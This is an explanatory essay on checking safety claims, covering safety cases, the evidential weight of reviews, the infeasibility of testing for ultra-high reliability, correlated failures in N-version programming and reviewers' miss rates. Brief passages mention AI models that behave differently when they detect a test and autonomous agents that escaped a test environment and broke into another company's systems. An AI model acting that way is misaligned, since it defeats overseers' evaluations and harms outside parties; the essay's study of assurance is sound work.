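# Human Verification of Safety Claims and the Problem of Paper Compliance

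## What does it take to check a claim that a system is safe?

Before an airliner carries passengers or a new drug pump reaches a hospital ward, its maker has to persuade a regulator or another authorised body that it is safe. The maker submits a safety claim, which is a statement that the system will not cause a named harm, or will do so no more often than a stated rate, in stated conditions of use. The body examines the claim and, if satisfied, certifies the system, which means it formally decides that the system meets a set of requirements. Passengers and patients rely on that decision because they cannot inspect the system themselves.

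An approval can be valid and still provide little evidence that a system is safe. Reviewers may receive every required document, find the paperwork in order and sign, even though nothing they did would have distinguished a safe system from a dangerous one. Nominal compliance, or paper compliance, means meeting the documentary or procedural requirements of a safety rule without evidence that the system is safe. Substantive assurance means justified confidence in a safety claim, based on checks that would probably have exposed a problem if there were one.

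A safety claim has to be reasonably precise before anyone can check it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on safety-critical computer systems, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they separate how safe the system is from how confident the assessors are in that figure. For example, assessors might be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour of operation, meaning that they expect to be wrong about one time in twenty. A reviewer has to ask for both the failure rate and the confidence, because a manufacturer can quote a very low failure rate with almost no evidence for it.

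### What a certificate covers

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. It defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, which are needs or expectations that somebody has stated. In an audit, the auditor gathers relevant information and judges objectively how far the thing being assessed fulfils those requirements. ISO/IEC reserve "certification" for statements by a third party, one that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A maker that vouches for its own product issues a declaration. If a consultant does the assessment for the maker and under its control, the assessment still counts as the maker's own.

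All these terms depend on written requirements, so an auditor can do the job perfectly and still miss a hazard that nobody thought to write a requirement for. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to an earlier step, where engineers decide whether the requirements cover all the hazards.

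### A safety case for a pump battery

A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that people can use a system for a particular purpose without too much risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process: the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise. A list of tests passed or standards followed is not a safety case, because somebody still has to explain why passing those tests or following those standards means the system is safe enough.

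The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommends safety cases for infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. Reported problems with these pumps had included battery failures, alarm failures and wrong doses. In some reports, the manufacturer listed the problem as "unknown", and later analysis traced many of these problems to the pump's design. The agency's 2014 guidance describes three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is information such as test data, analysis or expert opinion. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

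Suppose a drug pump has a battery so that a patient can walk to the bathroom. The manufacturer claims that a flat battery will not leave a patient without the drug, and breaks this claim into smaller ones. The example follows one about an imaginary pump in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009).

| Smaller claim | Evidence | A doubt the reviewer could raise |
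|---|---|---|
| The alarm starts 10 to 15 minutes before the battery dies | Timed tests; analysis of the software that estimates remaining charge | Did the tests include worn batteries, which drain faster? |
| Ten minutes is enough for a nurse to arrive and plug the pump in | Response times from the ward | Did anyone take times at night? |
| The nurse will hear the alarm and recognise it | Trials with other equipment running | Do nurses on this ward hear so many alarms that they ignore some? |

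The argument is the reasoning that connects the rows. If the alarm sounds early enough, and a nurse notices it and can get there, the drug keeps flowing. The conclusion doesn't follow if any row is missing.

Now suppose the manufacturer's file holds only the first row, written as a requirement. Testers run old and new batteries down five hundred times, and the alarm meets the requirement every time. But on the night shift, a nurse needs twelve minutes to reach the far beds, so some patients will lose their drug even though the pump meets the requirement. Weinstock and Goodenough object to free-standing requirements because a reader cannot tell which hazard the requirement was meant to prevent, or whether ten minutes was the right number.

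A reviewer who has the full case can start with its structure, checking that every claim leads up to the main one and that every branch ends in evidence. It is harder to judge whether each claim follows from the claims or evidence beneath it. Weinstock and Goodenough list several ways it may not. A claim may cover only conditions that users will rarely meet. Two pieces of evidence may share a weakness, or a manufacturer may offer a clean accident record as if it showed that a hazard is under control. A specific reason to doubt a step or a piece of evidence is called a defeater, and the right-hand column of the table lists three possible ones. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to write defeaters into the case, and to finish only when they have refuted each one or openly accepted it as a remaining risk.

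### Improving safety, assessing it and demonstrating it

*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) distinguishes three purposes of safety work, all of which apply to the pump. Fitting a bigger battery is "ensurance" because it makes the pump safer. Running the battery down to see how long it lasts is assessment because the engineers learn something they did not know. Compiling the results for the regulator is assurance because it demonstrates safety to people who took no part in the other work.

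An activity meant to demonstrate safety can also improve it. An engineer trying to prove that a design meets its safety requirements may find a bug, and fixing it makes the product safer. This does not always happen. Rae and Alexander observe that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger. If it would not have, people become more confident than their knowledge of real problems warrants, which Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

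### How much a pass is worth

We can express the regulators' assumption as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is worthless, however much of it there is. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same idea when they ask whether evidence for a claim would also support the opposite claim. They also warn against confusing what someone measured with what someone wants to know. For example, tests may show that an alarm sounded every time, but the useful claim is that the nurse will have time to act, and the test results might look the same if that claim were false.

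Suppose 1,000 systems come up for review and 10% of them are unsafe. Two teams of reviewers each pass 99% of the safe ones and differ only in how many unsafe ones they let through.

| | Weak review | Strong review |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems passed, of 900 | 891 | 891 |
| Unsafe systems passed, of 100 | 95 | 20 |
| Certificates issued | 986 | 911 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04 | 0.99 / 0.20 = 4.95 |
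| Chance that a certified system is unsafe | 95 / 986 ≈ 9.6% | 20 / 911 ≈ 2.2% |

Before any review, the system has a 10% chance of being unsafe. A pass from the weak review lowers that only to about 9.6%, while a pass from the strong one lowers it to about 2.2%. Both teams issue the same certificate. A manufacturer of safe products would not notice the difference either, because both teams treat safe products identically. To compare the reviews, someone has to know how often each one passes unsafe systems.

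Even the strong review leaves considerable risk. To reduce the chance that a system is unsafe from 10% to 0.1%, reviewers who pass 99% of safe systems would have to catch more than 99% of unsafe ones. A second strong review helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. About 4 unsafe systems would then pass both reviews, and the chance of danger would fall below 0.5%. If the second team reads the same file and misses the same things, the 20 unsafe systems that passed the first review will also pass the second.

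### What reviewers need

Whether reviewers catch 5 unsafe systems in a hundred or 80 depends a great deal on their verification capacity, which is the access, expertise, time, tools and independence they need to check a claim. Much of the recent research on verification capacity concerns AI and uses some terms specific to that field.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as no more than a year behind the best. The developer is the organisation that trains the model or significantly extends its abilities. In a behavioural evaluation, testers give the model tasks and examine its outputs. In red-teaming, they attack it to see whether they can provoke harmful behaviour. A system card is a document, usually from the developer, that describes a system's properties and risks.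 A company safety framework is a developer's general policy for assessing and reducing the risks of its frontier systems, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting.

Access to an AI model ranges from black-box, where the reviewer can only send queries and read the answers, to white-box, where the reviewer can inspect all of the model's internals. How much the level of access matters depends on the claim. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access each had. Some had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. For this task, more queries and a larger auditing network helped most, and access to the model's internals added little because the answer was in the outputs. Other auditors had to detect a developer who passed off the model's response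 to one input as its response to another. Those given only the model's yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however much data or computing power they had.

Given enough queries, a reviewer without deep access can still measure what a system does, but may be unable to tell whether its answers are genuine. The reviewer can also report that the company refused deeper access. Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company withholds access without good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Laws can make the problem worse by requiring claims that outsiders cannot check. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a company may satisfy a statute with its own documents while an independent reviewer remains unable to verify the claim in them. They use the term "audit gap"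 for the difference between the access needed to verify such a claim and the access independent reviewers have.

Tools include test equipment, software for inspecting records and, for AI, computing power. A reviewer without a rig for draining pump batteries can still read the manufacturer's test log and ask why it lists no worn batteries, but has to trust the timings. Even good tools need checking. Goyal and colleagues also built lie detectors for language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, with full access and the most data, but 0.67 on other kinds.

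Expertise is harder to borrow than equipment. Someone who knows how safety cases work but has never worked on a ward can follow the whole pump argument and find a claim that has no supporting evidence. They probably won't know that ten minutes is too short at night. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms bring in specialists or form consortia, because a single firm may lack the necessary range of expertise.

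In a few weeks, auditors can reach the lowest of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define. At this level, they can detect dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. They cannot detect deliberate concealment or gaps between the documentation and what staff do. For the next level, auditors gather direct evidence over months, which Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate costs a million dollars or more. Investigators can get much less time. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues write that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model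 involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the investigators' report.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. A reviewer on the developer's payroll may have everything else on the list, and may find more faults than any outsider would, which the developer can act on. But a developer gains from an early release, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off too soon. If that pressure works, more unsafe systems pass, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls by an amount that an outsider who sees only the signature cannot know.

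## Can testing show that a complex system is safe enough?

In the pump example, the alarm met its requirement in all five hundred tests. From these results, we can estimate an upper limit on how often the alarm is likely to fail, and each further success lowers that limit slightly. Some safety claims require a limit so low that the tests would take longer than a human lifetime.

### How long the test has to run

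If a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. A system that fails once every 1,000 hours on average therefore has a 37% chance of passing a 1,000-hour test. Testers need a longer test to rule such a system out.

By convention, testers have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r if a system with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of passing. The chance of passing a test of T hours is e^(−rT), and setting this to 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so testers need about 3/r hours without a failure. For 99% confidence they need about 4.6/r hours. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates both figures for the reliability levels in an international safety standard.

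The same reasoning applies to systems that act only when called on. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1−p)^n, so showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p uses without a failure. Five hundred alarm tests without a failure support, at most, a claim that the alarm fails less than once in 167 uses. A claim of less than one failure in a million uses requires about 3 million uses without a failure.

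| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Below 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Below 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| Below 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The last row is a real requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a US aviation rule that allows civil airliners less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

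If testers see one failure and leave the fault in place, they need about 4.7/r hours in total instead of 3/r. Running more copies at once shortens the test, but a thousand machines would still need 342 years to reach 3 billion hours.

Speeding up tests helps more when a system receives inputs rarely. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If it handles ten inputs a second, as a flight controller does, testers running it at normal speed would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. If it handled one input a day, and each took a tenth of a second to test, the average wait would be about 16 months. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real systems can be tested this quickly, partly because testers also have to check whether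 each answer is right.

### What the formula takes for granted

The 3/r rule assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the system stays the same, that one trial does not affect the next, and that somebody notices every failure.

Ladkin shows how a small difference in use can make a long operating record poor evidence of safety. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its critical job. A buyer might study years of records in which that combination never occurred, then install the software somewhere it occasionally does. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. AI is also difficult to test because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

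Changing a system also makes its past record weaker evidence of safety. A fix for one fault may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. Engineers can try to save time with a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how failures become rarer as faults are removed. But the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

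Trials can also depend on one another. A sudden change in driving conditions may cause a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row, and software that corrupts its own memory may keep failing afterwards. Ten thousand miles on one dry motorway provide far less information than the same distance on different roads. According to Ladkin, engineers can often achieve independent trials for software that returns to a known state after each use, as some nuclear protection systems do. Achieving them for an operating system, which accumulates state from start-up to shutdown, looks nearly infeasible.

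In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheap computing now lets engineers simulate very large numbers of tests. This makes it more important that the simulator is accurate and that the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each answer is correct, is right. If the oracle contains the same misunderstanding as the system, the tests will not expose it, however many are run.

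### What a clean record predicts

A confidence level describes how often a bad system would pass the test, but a passenger would rather know how likely this particular system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered that question with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it using evidence.

Suppose an assessor starts out knowing almost nothing about a system's failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving another thousand, and about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million.

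This agrees with the 3/r rule. The same assessor is 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours, but a system with a rate near that limit would probably fail within the next 1,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is quite so ignorant. So they asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their two examples, the assessor already gave it a 46% or 50% chance before the test began, so almost all of the final confidence came from the initial belief.

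A system that fails once in a billion hours will almost certainly pass a 1,000-hour test, but a system that fails once in a million hours, a thousand times too often, will also pass 99.9% of the time. The likelihood ratio, described in the previous section, is therefore about 1.001, so a pass hardly helps to distinguish the two systems.

### Looking inside the system

Engineers can examine how a system works inside as well as test it as a whole. For hardware, they can measure how often each part fails and calculate how often the whole system will. If three computers vote on every decision, one can fail without harm. When the computers fail independently, the chance that two fail together is tiny, and engineers can calculate it without waiting to see it happen.

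The analogous method for software is N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification and the programs vote. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 hours.

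To get a useful figure, testers therefore have to find out how often two programs fail on the same input. The whole system fails at least as often as any one pair fails together, so each pair's joint failure rate must meet the target set for the whole system. Testing for joint failures would therefore take the same 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli could not rule out a cleverer formula, but any general model of joint failures would itself need testing at these extreme levels before anyone could rely on it.

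A long test can also mislead. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run the system for a century and probably see no joint failure. If they concluded that the programs failed independently, they would estimate about 3 system failures in 10 billion hours, which is less than 1/300 of the true rate.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson found that programs written by different people tend to fail together. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked independently, using the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all of them on the same million tests.

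Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For example, some students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

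Knight and Leveson had tested only one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience, so they did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. They did reject the idea that the specification caused the shared mistakes, since it had been used in an earlier experiment and the mistakes came from misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents used 23 models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 attempts passed the 200 initial tests. If the programs had failed independently, 115 joint failures would have been expected in a million tests, but there were 429. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs.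 Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. Groups in which most programs had the shared mistake still failed about 419 times. Having several programs vote is a reasonable way to reduce failures, but multiplying their failure rates together gives a poor estimate of how many remain.

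### Adding other evidence to the tests

Since a short test adds so little to an assessor's initial belief, the assessor might look to a company's past successes to justify a strong initial belief. Suppose a development method has produced n systems and all of them proved good enough. For an assessor who knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system will be good enough at (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in a row, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system won't be good enough. Even this estimate assumes that the new system is a fair sample of the same kind of work.

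Mathematical proof can do better than testing on a narrow question. A proof covers every input, including ones no tester would think of, but it applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. It doesn't cover conditions the description leaves out, such as the ward at night. Littlewood and Strigini also wanted records of how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, and in 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting them.

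Combining a good development record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone. Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement was real but far too small. Aircraft certifiers had already faced this problem. The industry's software guidance set no numerical target for software errors because its drafters had found no sufficiently reliable method of estimating their probability. Instead, it offered guidelines on good practice and documentation. These practices may well produce excellent software, but a developer can document every one of them and still not know the software's failure rate.

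Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way to combine tests with other evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete set of starting beliefs, covering every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the result is the least favourable answer from all the complete sets that fit those beliefs.

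Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a simple case. The assessor has some confidence, θ, that the system meets an engineering goal, ε, which is stricter than the required limit, b. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and any other system is only just over the limit. After n independent uses without a failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the system meets the limit:

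θ(1−ε)^n / [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−b)^n]

Suppose the limit is one failure in a million uses and the goal is one in ten million.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean uses needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |

Good prior evidence can make most of the testing unnecessary, but the most extreme claims still require too much. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours and the goal is ten times stricter, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal still needs 830 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 95,000 years on one machine. The assessor also has to justify that initial confidence.

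Salako and Zhao then dropped the assumption that uses are independent. They found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, a growing run of successes can eventually lower it. A long run of successes may mean that failures are rare, or that successes and failures both come in long streaks and a streak of failures has yet to start. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even a small departure from independence can matter a lot. They add that the method is conservative only relative to a particular claim, set of beliefs and statistical model. An assessor who gets one of these wrong can still be overconfident.

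### Why airliners became so reliable anyway

The safety record of airliners seriously challenges this pessimism. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that tests can show at best a rate of one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. With 100 critical systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that rate would allow 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number was about 40, from all causes. The software was evidently far safer than testing could have shown.

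Bishop's explanation is that most failures don't cause accidents and that engineers repair the faults that cause them. Suppose a fleet has N dangerous faults, and each failure has a probability p_fix of leading to a successful repair and p_acc of causing an accident. If the fleet is grounded during repairs, the expected number of accidents over its lifetime is at most N × p_acc / p_fix. With one dangerous fault, a 10% chance of repair and a 0.1% chance of an accident, that comes to 0.01. If the fleet keeps flying and each repair takes three months, it comes to about 0.02.

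The formula does not include the failure rate, so the result holds even if testers have badly misjudged that rate. But someone has to estimate the number of dangerous faults before finding them, and fifty faults instead of one would mean fifty times as many expected accidents. Early passengers may also bear more of the risk, because they fly before the faults are repaired. Bishop noted that regulators and safety standards did not accept this type of argument.

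John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, writes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the critical systems of modern airliners go more than a billion hours between failures. He argues that tests and calculations could not have achieved this reliability, since each additional nine in 99.99% forces engineers to anticipate events ten times rarer. Manufacturers achieved it over decades by keeping the basic design stable and investigating every accident and near miss for anything their models had left out. They also delayed or gave up attractive innovations, because a new material or layout would have made some of the old lessons irrelevant.

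*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines the 1988 accident to Aloha Airlines Flight 243. Boeing had divided the 737's metal skin into small panels so that a tear would open one like a flap and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Over Hawaii, an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore away and a flight attendant was killed. Salt water had seeped between layers of the skin, and corrosion and metal fatigue had weakened a much larger area than the designers thought possible. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning an accident caused by a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false, and expects more of them in highly innovative systems.

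I find Downer's account convincing as an explanation of the record, though a history of one industry cannot show how much each practice contributed. It is much less useful as a guide for regulators. They can require more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications", but somebody has to decide which designs count as light, and the manufacturer benefits if its design does. Downer argues that good judgement about this depended on company culture, and sees signs of its decline in Boeing's recent troubles, including the 737 MAX crashes.

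### What helps with a new kind of system

A new kind of system has no long service record and cannot acquire one quickly. At Bishop's figure of 50 million flight hours a year, the world's airliners would need 60 years to accumulate 3 billion hours. Designers of a new system may also learn very little from past accidents to different machines. Assessors can use conservative Bayesian inference for a new system, but it mostly shows how little they can claim until they have strong evidence from other sources.

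Bishop's argument applies to other systems if failures are visible, people usually survive them, and engineers can quickly repair every copy, but not if the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

Designers can also avoid relying on any single component to have an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 by running about 30,000 representative demands without a failure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further protection the system needs. Those mechanisms should differ as much as possible, since similar ones may share a weakness. Bishop estimates that diverse software cuts dangerous failures by at most a factor of a hundred, and that human intervention under stress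 may add another factor of ten.

If the total evidence still falls short, Littlewood and Strigini suggest accepting a less demanding requirement, at least for the system's early years. They regard this as a social and political decision about how much risk to accept, and think engineers should not hide it by overstating the evidence.

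## How well do expert reviewers find flaws in a safety argument?

When tests cannot show that a system is safe enough, much depends on the argument in its safety case, and reviewers have to find any mistakes in it. Researchers have rarely measured how well people do this. They have more evidence on reviews of other technical documents, where a single reader typically misses about two-thirds of the defects.

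### Two readers and three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three industrial safety cases. One supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically. Another argued that a clay formation in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary argument for treating European airspace as a single system. The researchers chose these from eight public safety arguments because readers without industry expertise could follow them.

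Two of the researchers read each case separately and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. They compared notes and agreed on which passages contained fallacies. In the two aviation cases they read only the main argument diagrams, which filled nine pages in one case and two in the other. The waste case was 22 pages long.

The reviewers agreed on 45 fallacies: 29 in the aircraft-separation case, 14 in the airspace case and 2 in the waste case. The most common mistake in the aircraft-separation case was to support a claim with evidence about something else. For example, it gave four reasons why the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training works. The airspace case argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region was, without considering what happens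 when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The waste case gave no evidence for its claim that it treated uncertainties conservatively.

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were found by both readers. Part of the gap arose because one bad inference appeared 15 times in the aircraft-separation case, and one reader stopped marking it after the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 31 fallacies, 5 of which both readers found. Each reader also found two examples of misleading language in that case, but not the same two. In the waste case, one reader found nothing wrong, and the other marked three passages, one of which they later agreed was sound.

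This is a very small study, and the readers were researchers looking for fallacies rather than assessors deciding whether to approve a system. They did not judge whether the systems were dangerous, and nobody knows how many fallacies both of them missed. Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for, and planned controlled trials to find out whether the list would help. One of the fallacies is arguing from ignorance, in which the author claims that no other hazards exist because there is no evidence of any. That argument is acceptable only if somebody has searched thoroughly for other hazards.

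Public material for such studies is still scarce. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the doubts people have raised about safety cases into seven categories. Its literature search covered twenty years, but the final sample was six safety arguments, some from the researchers' own work on small drones.

### How many known defects do readers find?

To measure what readers miss, researchers need a document whose defects they already know. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues gave NASA software developers specifications with planted defects. Two of the specifications, for a cash machine and a parking garage, were 16 or 17 pages long and had 27 or 29 defects. Two others came from NASA flight software and had 15 defects each. Twelve developers took part in a pilot in 1994, and another fourteen took part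 in the main experiment in 1995.

The developers worked alone, using their usual method of review. Basili and colleagues then simulated teams of three by pooling the defects individual readers found. The last column of the table shows what a team would find if its members' chances of missing a defect were independent.

| Documents | Found by one reader | Found by a team of three | Expected if independent |
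|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1994 | 21% | 44% | 50% |
| NASA, 1994 | 14% | 30% | 35% |
| General, 1995 | 25% | 48% | 57% |
| NASA, 1995 | 47% | 79% | 85% |

Extra readers helped a lot, but every team found fewer defects than expected if readers missed defects independently. Some defects were harder for everyone to find, just as the separately written programs in the previous section tended to fail on the same inputs.

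Basili and colleagues then taught each developer to read as a designer, a tester or a user. A tester, for example, had to devise a test for every requirement and check whether the document gave enough information to do so. In 1995, teams with one reader of each kind found 62% of the defects in the general documents and 85% in the NASA ones. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because everyone used their usual method first. In an earlier experiment that Basili and colleagues describe, readers with a checklist did no better than readers with no set method.

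*A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports that other inspections found between 8.5% and 92.7% of defects, with a mean of 34% and a median of 30%.

Medical journals get similar results from their peer reviewers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the BMJ to one of two kinds of training or to a control group. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper they read and no more than 3 in either of the next two. Short training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve how well they detect errors.

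The BMJ reviewers who did not recommend rejection had found fewer errors than those who did, so an approval may come from the reviewer who noticed the fewest.

Suppose a system is unsafe because of a single flaw in its safety case, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding it, so they pass 70% of such systems. If they also pass 99% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4, which is much closer to the weak review in the first section than to the strong one. This is only an illustration, because specifications and medical papers are not safety cases. A safety assessor may have months to work and can question the developer, but usually has far more to read.

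### Estimating what everyone missed

Reviewers of a real safety case don't know how many flaws it contains, but they can estimate the number from how much their findings overlap. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, Eick and colleagues first applied it to software inspections.

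Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. The first reviewer therefore found 4 of the second reviewer's 10, or 40%. If the first reviewer found 40% of all the flaws, and that came to 12, there must be 30 in total. In general, if the reviewers find a and b flaws and share m of them, the estimate is:

total flaws ≈ a × b / m

Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so they should expect another 12 that neither has found.

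We can apply this formula to Greenwell and colleagues' results. In the airspace case, the two readers found 10 and 8 fallacies, with 4 in common, which gives an estimate of 20 in total and 6 unfound. In the aircraft-separation case, counting the repeated inference once, they found 12 and 4, with only 1 in common. The estimate is 48, but one more shared finding would have halved it to 24. In the waste case they had no findings in common, so the formula gives no estimate. With so few shared findings, the estimates are very unreliable. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable results.

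The method also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Reviewers with the same training usually break this assumption, because they notice and overlook the same kinds of flaw. They then agree more often than the method assumes, and the estimate comes out too low.

Suppose the safety case for the drug pump has 40 flaws, and two software engineers review it. Ten of the flaws are gaps in the logic, and each engineer has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other 30 concern how nurses work, and each engineer has only a 10% chance of finding any one of those.

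| | Logic | Nursing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the case | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Found by each engineer, on average | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Found by both, on average | 6.4 | 0.3 | 6.7 |

The estimate is 11 × 11 / 6.7, or about 18 flaws. The engineers have found about 15 between them, so they will think 3 remain when about 25 actually do.

If there are N flaws and both reviewers have the same chance of finding any given flaw, the estimated total will be close to N/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of those chances across flaws divided by their average. The estimate is therefore too low unless every flaw is equally easy to find. Flaws that neither reviewer could notice don't affect it, so a safety case could contain a hundred such flaws and the engineers would still conclude that only 3 remained.

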